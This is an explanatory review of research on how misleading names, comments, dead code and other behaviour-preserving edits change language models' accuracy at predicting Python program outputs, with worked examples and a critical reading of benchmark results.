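# How misleading names, comments and dead code affect language models' reasoning about programs

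## Predicting a program's output as a test of code reasoning

Programmers use large language models to write and complete functions, find bugs and explain unfamiliar files. These tasks all require some ability to tell what code does when it runs, which researchers call code reasoning. The simplest test of this ability is output prediction, in which the model is given a short program and an input and must say what the program returns without running any code.

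Renaming a variable from `total` to `x7`, adding a false comment or inserting a branch that never runs does not change the value a program returns, so it should not change a model's prediction of that value. Language models' predictions often change anyway. Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, made edits of this kind to 1,279 problems and found that the accuracy of 17 models from 2024 and early 2025 fell by 23.2% on average. What we can infer about a model's reasoning from such a fall depends a good deal on how the test works.

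### One function, traced by hand

Lam and colleagues illustrate their edits with a small Python function from the coding-practice site LeetCode. Without the labels that give the types of its input and result, and with the two sides of its comparison swapped, it reads:

```python
def minimumCost(s):
    ans = 0
    for i in range(1, len(s)):
        if s[i] != s[i - 1]:
            ans += min(i, len(s) - i)
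    return ans
```

The problem is to state what `minimumCost(s='0011')` returns.

The variable `ans` starts at 0. The string has four characters, which Python numbers from 0, and the loop gives `i` the values 1, 2 and 3. At `i = 1` the code compares characters 0 and 1. Both are '0', so `ans` stays at 0. At `i = 2` it compares a '0' with a '1'. They differ, so the code adds the smaller of 2 and 4 − 2, which is 2, to `ans`. At `i = 3` both characters are '1', so `ans` doesn't change. The function returns 2, and none of these steps depends on the name `minimumCost`.

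Output prediction is an attractive test of code reasoning. A deterministic function returns one value for a given input, so each question has exactly one right answer, and marking needs no human judgement. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) puts the model's answer into a line of the form `assert f(input) == answer` and runs it. The line passes if the two sides match, and otherwise Python raises an error. The right answer also depends only on what the code does, whereas a model asked to summarise a function may be able to infer much of the summary from a well-chosen function name.

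Gu and colleagues pair output prediction with its reverse, input prediction, in which the model has to find any input that makes the program return a stated output. Several inputs may be correct, as when `minimumCost` returns 2 for '1100' and '010' as well as for '0011'. Input prediction therefore leaves more room for lucky shortcuts, which is one reason to treat output prediction as the cleaner test.

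Gu and colleagues concede that a Python interpreter already does this task perfectly, but argue that a good code model should still be able to follow execution as a strong programmer can. That argument rests mostly on what one would expect of a programmer. Their data give a better reason to use the task, because they show that it measures something that tests of code writing miss. Among base models, which have had no further training on instructions or on other models' answers, scores on output prediction rise with scores on HumanEval, a standard test of writing short functions. This relationship doesn't hold for models trained on the outputs of stronger ones. WizardCoder 34B, built on Code Llama 34B, raised the HumanEval score from 53.7% to 73.2% with no comparable gain in predicting inputs or outputs.

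A model can predict a program's output correctly through faulty reasoning, and a wrong prediction doesn't show where the reasoning failed. Researchers have begun to look for more detailed measures. One example is *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark whose subtitle includes the phrase "beyond output prediction".

### The two problem sets

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of problems, and they differ in ways that matter later.

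CRUXEval holds 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, all named `f`. Gu and colleagues prompted a language model, Code Llama 34B, with the names of 69 standard operations on strings, lists and dictionaries, and it produced 102,000 functions with 489,306 input-output pairs. The researchers then removed functions that used decimal arithmetic, random behaviour or outside libraries, or that ran for more than two seconds, and drew 800 at random from the rest. They wanted problems that a good programmer could solve in a minute or so without writing anything down.

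One part of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, tests output prediction under the name "code execution". To build it, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) started from about 2,000 correct solutions that people had submitted to LeetCode. They filtered out the long and computation-heavy ones, inspected the rest by hand, and ended with 479 problems, including `minimumCost`. The programs are more complex than CRUXEval's, some with nested functions or imported libraries, and they keep the meaningful names their programmers chose. The 479 problems come from only 85 LeetCode tasks, an average of more than five per task, so they are not fully independent of one another.

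CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench are no longer hard in their original form. In early 2024 GPT-4 got about 63% of CRUXEval's output predictions right when it answered at once. A year later the three reasoning models that Lam and colleagues tested scored between 93% and 98% on the unedited CRUXEval problems and about 99% or higher on LiveCodeBench. Researchers still use both sets. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them among the tests of execution reasoning, along with CRUXEval-X, a translation of CRUXEval into 19 other programming languages. The near-perfect scores are useful for studying misleading edits, because a model that solves almost every original problem can plainly do the task, so a failure on an edited version calls for an explanation.

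### Ways of answering, and how to score them

How a model answers matters as much as which model it is. In direct answering, the model gives its prediction immediately. Lam and colleagues show it two solved examples, tell it to output only the answer, and cap the reply at 200 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In step-by-step, or chain-of-thought, prompting, the model writes out the execution line by line before giving its prediction, much as in the trace above. For this, Lam and colleagues provide one solved example with its steps and cap the reply at 2,000 tokens. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini or DeepSeek-R1 don't need to be asked for steps, because they are trained to produce a long internal chain of reasoning, often with self-checking, before any answer. Lam and colleagues give these models the direct prompt, arguing that a second instruction to reason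 would be redundant and would make the comparison unfair.

Written steps suit output prediction particularly well, since each step corresponds to an operation with a known result. GPT-4's score on CRUXEval rose from about 63% to 82% when it wrote out its steps. But Gu and colleagues found many problems that GPT-3.5 and the Code Llama models got right when answering directly and wrong after writing out their steps, though they found few such problems for GPT-4.

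The standard score is Pass@1, the percentage of problems that a model gets right with one answer. A model's output is partly random, so researchers often average over several answers to each problem. LiveCodeBench uses ten, while CodeCrash uses three for direct answering but only one for step-by-step prompting. Lam and colleagues report that in about 96% of cases, the three direct answers to a problem were either all right or all wrong. Gu and colleagues estimate that, for a set of 800 problems, sampling answers adds 0.2 percentage points of noise and the choice of problems adds roughly 1.5, and they warn against ranking two models on a gap of that size. A comparison between original and edited versions of the same problems should be less noisy, because an unusually hard problem is hard in both versions, but a drop of one point is still weak evidence that the edits had an effect.

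A drop in accuracy can be expressed in percentage points or relative to the starting score, and the two are easy to confuse. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, scored 67.78% on the original LiveCodeBench problems and 39.74% once they carried misleading comments. That is a drop of 67.78 − 39.74 = 28.04 percentage points, or a relative drop of 28.04 / 67.78 = 41.4%. Relative drops make models of different strength easier to compare, but they also look bigger. A ten-point drop is a relative drop of 11% for a model that starts at 90% and 25% for one that starts at 40%. CodeCrash's headline figure of 23.2% is a relative drop, and it is a weighted average in which a combination of all the structural edits counts for half.

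### Changing the text and keeping the result

An edit is useful here only if the program still returns what it did before. Such an edit is called a behaviour-preserving change, and the usual first step in making one is to parse the program into a syntax tree. Each construct (a loop, a comparison, an assignment) is a node in the tree, with its names and constants as leaves. A script can then rename the variable `s` in `minimumCost` by changing only the nodes that stand for that variable. A plain search-and-replace on the letter would also change `ans` and the function's own name.

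After the edit, software turns the tree back into program text. Lam and colleagues then run the edited program on the original input and keep it only if the result is still correct. They also put the unedited program through the same parsing and regeneration, which removes existing comments and makes the layout uniform. Otherwise, a difference in score might come only from spacing. Running the edited program on the original input doesn't prove that it matches the unedited one on every possible input, but output prediction involves only that input.

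Applied to `minimumCost`, renaming replaces every telling name with a placeholder. Under CodeCrash's scheme the function looks like this, and the call becomes `f(Var_1='0011')`:

```python
def f(Var_1):
    Var_2 = 0
    for Var_3 in range(1, len(Var_1)):
        if Var_1[Var_3] != Var_1[Var_3 - 1]:
            Var_2 += min(Var_3, len(Var_1) - Var_3)
    return Var_2
```

The trace is the same as before, step for step, and ends at 2. It is just more tiresome to read.

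A second edit rewrites the condition in a roundabout form. One of CodeCrash's templates compares the original condition with something that is always true:

```python
        if (s[i] != s[i - 1]) == (s == s):
```

Since `s == s` is always true, the whole line is true exactly when the two characters differ. Other templates wrap the condition in an unnamed function that runs immediately, or convert it to a number and back.

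Dead code is code that never runs or never affects the result. Lam and colleagues insert three kinds: global variables that share a name with a local one, branches whose condition is always false, and functions that would call themselves for ever if anything called them. With one of each, the function might begin as follows, with the loop and the return line unchanged below:

```python
ans = 7
def minimumCost(s):
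    def again():
        return again()
    ans = 0
    if s != s:
        ans = len(s)
```

The function still returns 2 because the 7 belongs to a different variable with the same name, nothing calls `again`, and no string differs from itself.

The two remaining edits leave the working code alone and add false statements about it. A misleading comment misdescribes what a line does. In CodeCrash's version of the example, this one sits above the loop that does all the work:

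```python
    # The loop's purpose is for clarity, not computation.
```

Another, on the last line, describes the function as one that turns every input into zero. A false answer hint is more specific, and states a plausible but wrong return value:

```python
    return ans  # The return value is 3
```

Python discards comments before it runs a program, so these two edits cannot change the result. For the same reason, comments are not part of the syntax tree, so a script has to add them to the regenerated text. Lam and colleagues also put misleading messages into print statements. These statements run and print text, but they don't change the return value.

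### Earlier uses of the same edits

Researchers were using these edits around 2020, before the models in CodeCrash existed, to attack small neural networks that labelled or summarised code. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) give the example of code2seq, a network that guesses a function's name from its body. It correctly guessed `indexOfTarget` for one Java function, but changed its guess to `search` after a few logging statements were added. Across a test set, code2seq had an F1 score of 41.4, which measures how well the words of the guessed name match the real one. Inserting a print statement at random lowered the score by 3.8 points. The score fell by 10.2 points when the researchers used the network's gradients to choose printed text meant to do the most damage. *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through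 Code Transformation* (2022) lists several similar attacks from those years, many of which relied on renaming variables.

Later studies tested models that write code. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied more than 30 edits to task descriptions, names, syntax and layout, and tested the code generators CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J. Syntax edits, which in *ReCode* included dead code and renamed variables, reduced performance most. The largest CodeGen model completed 54.9% of half-written HumanEval functions correctly, and 15.9% after syntax edits. The second figure isn't comparable with CodeCrash's averages because it is a worst case, in which a problem counted as solved only if the model succeeded on all five random variants of every syntax edit. *CCTEST* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied nine edits to the inputs of eight code-completion systems, including GitHub Copilot, and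 flagged errors on 33,540 of 182,464 test inputs. Because there is no single correct way to complete a program, it looked for completions that differed sharply from those for other versions of the same input. This method measures consistency, so it can miss errors that a system repeats across versions.

CodeCrash applies several of CCTEST's edits to output prediction, a task with one right answer. Much of the earlier work reworded task descriptions instead, which requires people to judge whether the meaning has survived. Wang and colleagues asked five annotators about each example, and a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved for 90% of the examples. The other 10% remain in doubt, whereas running an edited program shows whether its output has changed for a given input. In their conference slides, Lam and colleagues also argue that a model that works only on tidy code will soon run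 into trouble, because real codebases contain outdated comments, meaningless names and unreachable branches.

### What a drop can mean

If a model answers 2 for the original `minimumCost` and something else for an edited version, it may have relied on surface cues, such as names and comments, instead of following the code, but the changed answer alone doesn't prove this. Gu and colleagues describe a similar case from CRUXEval, a function with two arguments, `prefix` and `s`, whose body is `str.removeprefix(prefix, s)`. This removes `s` from the front of `prefix`, although the names suggest the reverse. For the inputs 'hymi' and 'hymifulhxhzpnyihyf' there is nothing to remove, so the function returns 'hymi'. GPT-4 answered 'fulhxhzpnyihyf', the result of removing the prefix from the longer string. Gu and colleagues say only that the name might have misled GPT-4, and they are right to be cautious,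 since it may simply have mixed up the order of the arguments.

Some edits also make the output harder for anyone to predict, so a model's accuracy can drop even if it doesn't put misplaced trust in names or comments. The rewritten condition above adds two comparisons to each pass through the loop, and dead code adds lines that a careful reader must check before ignoring. A model that follows the code but makes occasional mistakes will make more of them on a longer path. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it finishes ten steps without a mistake in 90% of cases and sixteen steps in 85%.

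The model may also have known the answer already. LeetCode's problems come with example inputs and outputs, and their solutions circulate widely. Jain and colleagues found signs that some models had trained on them. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September 2023, the month the model was released. The instruction-tuned version showed a similar decline on code execution. Performance on problems from AtCoder, another contest site, stayed much steadier over the same months. If a model recognises `minimumCost` and recalls something about it, renaming the function to `f` may remove that help. CRUXEval's functions were new when Gu and colleagues published them in January 2024, but later models may have trained on them.

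The edits differ in how well they separate these explanations. Renaming adds no steps, so extra computation can't explain a drop in accuracy, but it removes both helpful names and familiar text, and the loss of either could. Dead code keeps the names but gives the model more to read. The false answer hint is the easiest to interpret because it adds only one short comment and leaves every name and line of working code unchanged, so neither length nor lost familiarity can account for much of a drop. If a model regularly answers 3 when the comment gives 3 as the answer, it very probably took the number from the comment, since a mistake in tracing the loop could produce various numbers.

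## Experiments that change the structure of the code

Some structural changes lower accuracy much more than others. Lam and colleagues had 17 models answer directly and found that rewriting conditions lowered accuracy by 1.63 percentage points on average, while adding dead code lowered it by 6.46. Combining both changes with renamed variables lowered it by 14.04.

### Roundabout conditions and dead code

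Rewriting conditions had a small but consistent effect. Each of the 17 models answered two problem sets, and accuracy fell in 31 of the 34 cases. The average drop probably understates the effect on the programs that changed, because it includes programs with no `if` or `while` statement, which have no condition to rewrite. Even so, these models apparently coped well with roundabout conditions.

Dead code did about four times as much damage. Each of its three forms can mislead a reader in a different way. A reader who confuses the global variable `s = 59` with the parameter of `minimumCost(s)` will try to compare the characters of a number. Some of the always-false conditions are as plain as `False`, but others have to be worked out, such as `print(s)`, which prints the string and then returns `None`, which Python treats as false. The functions that would never finish include a pair that call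 each other and one with a loop that lengthens the list it is reading, and a reader has to check the rest of the program to confirm that nothing calls them. In the worked example, these additions lengthen `minimumCost` from 6 lines to 20.

Dead code lowered scores by an average of 7.99 points on CRUXEval but only 3.89 on LiveCodeBench, and 14 of the 17 models lost more on CRUXEval. Lam and colleagues attribute the difference to LiveCodeBench's meaningful names, which remain in place and may help a model tell working code from junk. The averages fit this explanation, but the difference could also arise because CRUXEval's functions are very short, so the inserted lines make up more of what the model reads.

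The drop from combining the edits was only slightly larger than the sum of the drops from each edit alone, although Lam and colleagues describe the effect as compounding. Renaming alone lowered scores by 4.56 points, which brings the sum of the three separate drops to 12.65, compared with 14.04 for the combination. On LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 25.19 points to the combination, more than the 20.53 total for the separate edits, while DeepSeek-V3 lost 24.15, less than its total of 26.09.

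The small excess may arise because renaming makes the dead code harder to tell apart from the rest of the program. When dead code is the only edit, the inserted parts have names like `TempVar1` and `funct8`, which look nothing like the names around them. But in the combined version of `minimumCost`, `Var_3` is both the counter in the loop that computes the answer and a variable in a function that never runs. The models didn't write out their reasoning, so we can't tell from their scores whether they confused the two. However, a transcript of DeepSeek-V3 reasoning through a program with all three edits shows how dead code can mislead a model.

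A later experiment suggests that the problem isn't limited to Python. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, tested four open-weight models on Java versions of CRUXEval and HumanEval problems. They turned output prediction into 3,300 true-or-false checks on what a program returns. They edited the programs in four ways: renaming, adding dead code, routing calls through an extra function (call indirection), and cutting the code into blocks with a loop that picks the next block to run (control-flow flattening). Accuracy fell by 5.7 to 12.5 points, but this result pools the four edits, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

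Those drops are larger than they look, because a model can get many true-or-false questions right by guessing. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 76.5% to 64.0% on the HumanEval problems. If true and false answers were about equally common, guessing would score about 50%, so the model lost nearly half of its margin over chance.

### Five small rewrites, and the reasoning behind correct answers

Dead code and roundabout conditions are deliberately awkward. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, used milder changes, of a kind that a programmer might make while tidying up. They called these changes mutations, and applied five of them to LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval:

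- renaming variables, with random strings such as `eAJMfVcq`
- mirroring a comparison, so that `n % 2 == 0` becomes `0 == n % 2`
- negating an `if` condition and swapping its two branches
- turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop
- unrolling a loop, which means taking out its last one or two passes and writing them in full below it

The first version of the paper tested six open-weight models. A 2026 version added Qwen3-Coder, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, for a total of nine. Each model had to complete an assertion with the program's output and explain its reasoning. A model that answered wrongly was told so and asked to try again, up to five times, except for SemCoder and Mistral, which couldn't take part in such an exchange. Because of these retries, the scores are a more lenient measure than Pass@1.

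In one of their examples, SemCoder, a model trained to describe a program's execution in words, correctly predicted the output of a short function that builds a set of numbers called `arr` and returns its sum. When the set was renamed `eAJMfVcq`, SemCoder got the answer wrong.

Most studies of output prediction check only whether the answer is right. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also used blind expert labelling to check whether correct answers on the original LiveCodeBench programs came with sound reasoning, meaning an accurate account of how the program gets from input to output. Between 10% and 50% of correct predictions from the models trained for code were based on flawed reasoning, as were up to 55% of those from Llama 3.2, the only general-purpose open model. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 gave nearly perfect answers with consistently sound explanations, but Orvalho and Kwiatkowska warn that both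 may have trained on LiveCodeBench, which came out in 2024, well before either model.

The true share of flawed reasoning may be higher, because some of the labels seem lenient. The program `isAcronym` checks whether a string matches the first letters of a list of words. Given the string 'a' and the words 'an' and 'apple', it should return False, because the first letters make 'aa'. The model GraniteCode first answered True. After being told this was wrong, it switched to False and explained that the first letters were 'an'. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska present this as a correct answer based on sound reasoning, although the explanation is mistaken and the feedback had left only one possible answer. In another example they present as sound reasoning, Llama 3.2 lists only 1 and 2 as the whole numbers from 1 to 3, adds the four from 5 to 8, and still gives the correct total of 7.

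It's also unclear how far these explanations reflect the way a model reached its answer. The prompt asks for the completed assertion and then the reasoning, and several models replied in that order, so their explanations may be separate attempts at the problem. GPT-5.2 gave 80 as the largest product obtainable from −4, −5 and −4 (the correct answer is 20), then correctly worked out in its explanation that all three multiply to −80.

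### The seventy-point drop

The 2026 version claims that accuracy falls by up to 70% after a mutation, with the strongest models among the worst affected. The largest drops occur on LiveCodeBench after loop unrolling, which writes out a loop's last pass separately. GPT-5.2 then scores 29.0% and Gemini 3 scores 29.6%, although both solve nearly all of the original programs. Taken at face value, these scores mean that two of the best models of late 2025 can no longer follow a loop after this change.

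The weaker models' results suggest something else. Most of them also keep about three-tenths of their original score, whatever that score was. A real increase in difficulty would be unlikely to affect strong and weak models in the same proportion, but a quirk of scoring would do exactly that. Suppose that a script can unroll only *M* of the *N* programs in a set, and that a model solves a fraction *a* of those *M*. If the programs that the script couldn't unroll count as failures, the model's score is

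*a* × *M* / *N*.

When *M*/*N* is 0.3, a model that solves every unrolled program scores 30%, and one that solves 40% of them scores 12%. On this reading, perhaps 145 of LiveCodeBench's 479 problems had an unrolled form, of which GPT-5.2 solved about 139 and Gemini 3 about 142.

Unrolling lowers the bound of a `while` loop, for instance from `i < n` to `i < n - 1`, and repeats the loop's body after the loop. Many programs might have no unrolled form, because some short Python solutions, such as the one-line `isAcronym`, contain no loop statement.

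This remains an inference, because the published tables give percentages of distinct programs without saying how many programs each mutation changed. But the 2025 version of the paper supports it. That version reports results for six of the same models under the same mutation, and there unrolling has only a modest effect:

| Model | Original (%) | After unrolling (%) | Gain if either the original or the unrolled version counts (points) | Gain if either the original or the renamed version counts (points) |
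|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma | 38.6 | 32.0 | 3.3 | 13.2 |
| GraniteCode | 34.0 | 27.0 | 0.6 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 2.3 | 15.4 |
| Mistral | 32.0 | 33.0 | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.0 | 60.0 | 5.6 | 20.9 |
| SemCoder | 48.0 | 48.0 | 4.0 | 23.6 |

No model lost more than about 8 points, and Mistral gained one. The two right-hand columns count a program as solved if the model solves it in either of two forms. Unrolling adds very few newly solved programs, fewer than any other mutation for all six models, as one would expect if there were few unrolled programs to solve. The simplest explanation for the difference between the two versions is that the earlier one divides by the number of unrolled programs and the later one by the number of all programs. If so, the 70-point drop is mostly an artefact, and unrolling probably lowers scores by a few points.

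Missing programs can't explain why Gemini 3 fell from 100% to 68.1% on LiveCodeBench after renaming. GPT-5.2 scored 98.5% after renaming, which it could not have done unless nearly every program had a renamed version.

Some scores may have gone up after renaming because models had more attempts. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska generated up to two variants of each program. If solving either variant counts as a success, a model gets up to two chances at a renamed program but only one at the original.

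The same doubt applies to Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's main measure of instability. In the 2025 version, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 62.0% of the original LiveCodeBench programs, but 93.1% in at least one of six forms. They reason that a model that reliably understood what code does would solve the same programs in every form, and the 31-point gap does show that the predictions are unstable. But the mutations may not have caused all of the instability. A model whose answers are partly random would also solve more programs if it had six attempts at the unchanged code, so the gain from mutation needs to be compared with the gain from repeated attempts.

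### New inputs, rewritten programs and exceptions

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on CRUXEval and found the opposite pattern, which suggests that Gemini 3 is not especially sensitive to names in general. After renaming, Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.4% and GPT-5.2 scored 75.8%. The two studies used different problem sets, prompts and replacement names, and at least one of these differences seems to matter more than any fixed difference between the models.

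Spiess and colleagues tested 14 models, 11 of them open-weight, and changed the inputs as well as the programs. For each CRUXEval program, a script altered the published input while keeping its type, so that a string stayed a string, then ran the program and recorded the result. They kept the 684 programs that yielded ten new inputs. The new inputs test whether a model can work out what a program does or knows only the published case. Unlike behaviour-preserving changes, they usually change the right answer.

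They also rewrote the programs in four ways: swapping the operands of an expression, swapping branches, exchanging `for` and `while` loops, and inserting dead code. They drew replacement names from 50 large Python projects, choosing common names more often. These names have nothing to do with the program, but they look natural, unlike the random strings that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska used.

| Model | Published inputs (%) | New inputs (%) | Programs with all ten new inputs right (%) | Rewritten programs (%) | Renamed variables (%) |
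|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.10 | 99.36 | 97.16 | 95.79 | 98.37 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.78 | 96.61 | 82.75 | 87.92 | 93.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.12 | 79.61 | 56.14 | 76.40 | 75.75 |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.25 | 65.06 | 33.48 | 57.87 | 66.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | 64.91 | 62.91 | 29.68 | 61.66 | 61.25 |

The last two columns use the full set of programs, on which the original scores were up to about a point higher.

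New inputs made little difference to most models. Open-weight models lost 1.1 points on average, and a few gained slightly. Rewriting the programs had a clearer effect on some models. GPT-5 Nano lost about 9 points, and the two Nemotron models, which Nvidia trained to reason about code, lost about 10 and 11. One base model, Qwen2.5 14B, gained 5 points.

GPT-5.2 stands out for dropping 20 to 24 points whatever was changed. Spiess and colleagues conclude that it is brittle, and are surprised that the smaller GPT-5 Nano beats it. They suggest that Nano may be a compressed model, which may have made it less prone to overfitting, but they have no direct evidence for this.

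Another of their results suggests a different explanation. When they added instructions about types and exceptions to the prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 76.17% on the published inputs and 75.98% on the new ones. This closed the gap of nearly 20 points, almost entirely by lowering the score on the published inputs. Most of GPT-5.2's scores on ordinary runs therefore lie between 75% and 80%, and the 99% on the published inputs with the original prompt is the exception.

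GPT-5.2 may have memorised the CRUXEval problems but recall them only when given the original prompt, since they had been public for almost two years when OpenAI released the model. The runs may also have differed in some other way. Spiess and colleagues used each company's default settings, which may allow the models different amounts of reasoning, and they note that models behind an API can change over time. In either case, GPT-5.2's 76% on renamed programs is about what it scored on unchanged programs with the other prompt, so the renaming itself may have barely lowered its score.

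Spiess and colleagues give the most weight to a stricter measure, the share of programs for which a model predicts the output correctly on all ten new inputs. They argue that a model that understands a program should be able to predict its output for any input. GPT-5.2 met this standard for 56% of programs, compared with 80% accuracy on single inputs. If its errors were spread at random, it would get all ten right for only about 10% of programs (0.796 to the tenth power). The actual figure is far higher because the errors are concentrated in some programs, while GPT-5.2 handles many others reliably. This pattern is more consistent with gaps in its understanding of particular operations than with general confusion.

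Some of the altered inputs made programs crash, and Spiess and colleagues collected these 834 cases into a separate test. With the original prompt, GPT-5.2 named the right exception (Python's term for a run-time error) in 14.8% of cases, compared with 48.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 72.0% for GPT-5 Nano. `TypeError`, which covers mistakes such as passing a function the wrong number of arguments, was the most common exception and one of the hardest to predict.

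The low scores depended heavily on the wording of CRUXEval's prompt, which calls for a value and doesn't mention exceptions. When the researchers added an instruction to report exceptions, with one solved example, GPT-5.2's score rose to 80.6%, Gemini 3 Pro's to 98.2% and GPT-5 Nano's to 88.5%. Evidently, the models could predict most crashes but had followed the original prompt literally. However, the longer prompt, which included instructions about both types and exceptions, lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on runs that don't crash from 81.4% to 76.0%, partly because the model now predicted exceptions that never happened.

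### Longer code and longer execution

Most of these experiments still show modest drops after the artefacts are excluded. Knowing what makes output prediction hard helps in judging how much extra length or steps contribute to these drops.

*CodeGlance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined which features of the original CRUXEval programs were associated with wrong answers from models in the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-4o families. The length of the execution trace, the number of lines that run for a given input, mattered most. Accuracy fell by 30% or more as traces lengthened to 20 steps, and it kept falling beyond that. The number of lines in the program mattered less. It had little effect up to about five lines, after which accuracy declined gradually. Cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program, made almost no difference over the range from 1 to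 5. Models seem able to handle branches as long as the path that runs is short.

Spiess and colleagues found a similar trend when they counted the decisions a program makes as it runs, such as checking an `if` condition or starting another pass through a loop. Across their 14 models, accuracy was 58.5% for runs with at most one decision and 33.7% for runs with more than 27. The overall relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.13), and accuracy barely changed between 5 and 15 decisions. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on runs with more decisions.

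Neither longer execution nor a larger number of possible paths can explain why dead code is so harmful. Dead code adds almost no work during execution, while a roundabout condition adds work on every pass through a loop. Yet Lam and colleagues found that dead code caused a drop four times as large as rewritten conditions did, so longer execution is probably not the main cause of the structural drops. Dead branches do add possible paths, but the number of paths hardly mattered in the CRUXEval analysis.

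Length is a better candidate for explaining the drop, since dead code more than tripled the length of `minimumCost`. But we can't use the CRUXEval analysis to estimate how much extra lines alone should hurt performance, because longer programs usually do more work, whereas dead lines do none. Comparing dead code with an equal number of harmless lines, such as accurate comments, would help settle this. If both hurt performance equally, length would be enough to explain the drop, but if dead code hurt it more, the models would have to be treating some of that code as live.

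Extra operations probably do explain part of the effect of the milder rewrites. In the 2025 version of Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's paper, swapping the branches of an `if` statement and negating its condition with `not` lowered the six models' average score by about 4 points on LiveCodeBench and 3 on CRUXEval. Mirroring a comparison, which adds no operation, lowered it by less than 2 points on LiveCodeBench and not at all on CRUXEval. These differences are small and may be partly due to chance, but they go in the direction one would expect if each added operation creates another opportunity for error.

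An edit can also lengthen a model's reasoning while adding little to the program's execution. Rong and colleagues show a model's answers to two versions of a Java program that computes a binomial coefficient, in this case the number of ways to choose 2 items from 3. In the original, the function was named `binomialCoefficient`, and the model recognised it, recalled the formula and answered 3, barely tracing the loop. In the edited version, which had meaningless names and several blocks of dead code, the model worked through every false condition and every pass of the loop before also answering 3. Both answers were right, but only the second depended on tracing the code. A model that usually relies on recall has many more chances to make a mistake when an edit makes it trace the code instead, even if the dead code itself never misleads it.

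## Experiments that remove or falsify names

Lam and colleagues replaced every name in a program with a placeholder such as `Var_1`. The scores of models answering directly fell by an average of 2.38 percentage points on CRUXEval and 8.20 on LiveCodeBench. Lam and colleagues attribute the larger drop on LiveCodeBench to the loss of function names like `minimumCost`. CRUXEval functions are already called `f`, so renaming affects only their parameters and variables.

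The averages fit that explanation, but the models differ. Thirteen of the 17 lost more on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and three large Llama models lost less. The three models with the highest original scores on LiveCodeBench (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) lost the most there, 16 to 18 points each. Renaming cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's lead over Gemini 1.5 Flash on LiveCodeBench from 21.7 points to 4.0 but barely changed its lead on CRUXEval. Most of the newer model's advantage on LiveCodeBench therefore depended on names, either because it made better use of their meaning or because it had memorized more LeetCode solutions.

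Names carry meaning, help a model retrieve memorised code, and keep symbols distinct, since `ans` and `i` are harder to mix up than `Var_2` and `Var_3`. CodeCrash's placeholders may weaken all three kinds of help, so the drop in performance alone can't show which of them matters.

### Four ways to rename a program

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tried four kinds of replacement name, which helps to separate these effects:

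- placeholders that show only what kind of thing they name, such as `method1` and `var1`
- look-alike names, which are strings of nearly identical characters
- names from an unrelated field, such as `adrenaline_fd` and `glucagon_d6`
- false names that suggest the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up

With look-alike names, `minimumCost` might become:

```python
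def lIlIl(lIIl):
    lIll = 0
    for lIlI in range(1, len(lIIl)):
        if lIIl[lIlI] != lIIl[lIlI - 1]:
            lIll += min(lIlI, len(lIIl) - lIlI)
    return lIll
```

For the input '0011' the trace still ends at 2, but it is now easy to lose track of which variable is which.

Le and colleagues used only programs with many possible paths, 96 from LiveCodeBench and 37 from ClassEval, a collection of Python classes. For ClassEval, the models had to predict the results of tests that call a class's methods. Each model answered five times and wrote out its steps, so the scores aren't comparable with CodeCrash's results for direct answering. The table gives Pass@1 in per cent.

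| Problem set | Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alike names | Unrelated field | False names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval | GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| ClassEval | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| ClassEval | DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| ClassEval | Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
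| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Look-alike names lowered accuracy the most on average, by about 9 points on ClassEval and 14 on LiveCodeBench. False names lowered it by about 4 and 3 points, respectively. The difference was clearest for GPT-4o, whose accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 82.9% to 68.7% with look-alike names but only to 82.3% with false ones. Look-alike names lowered accuracy more than false names in six of the eight rows.

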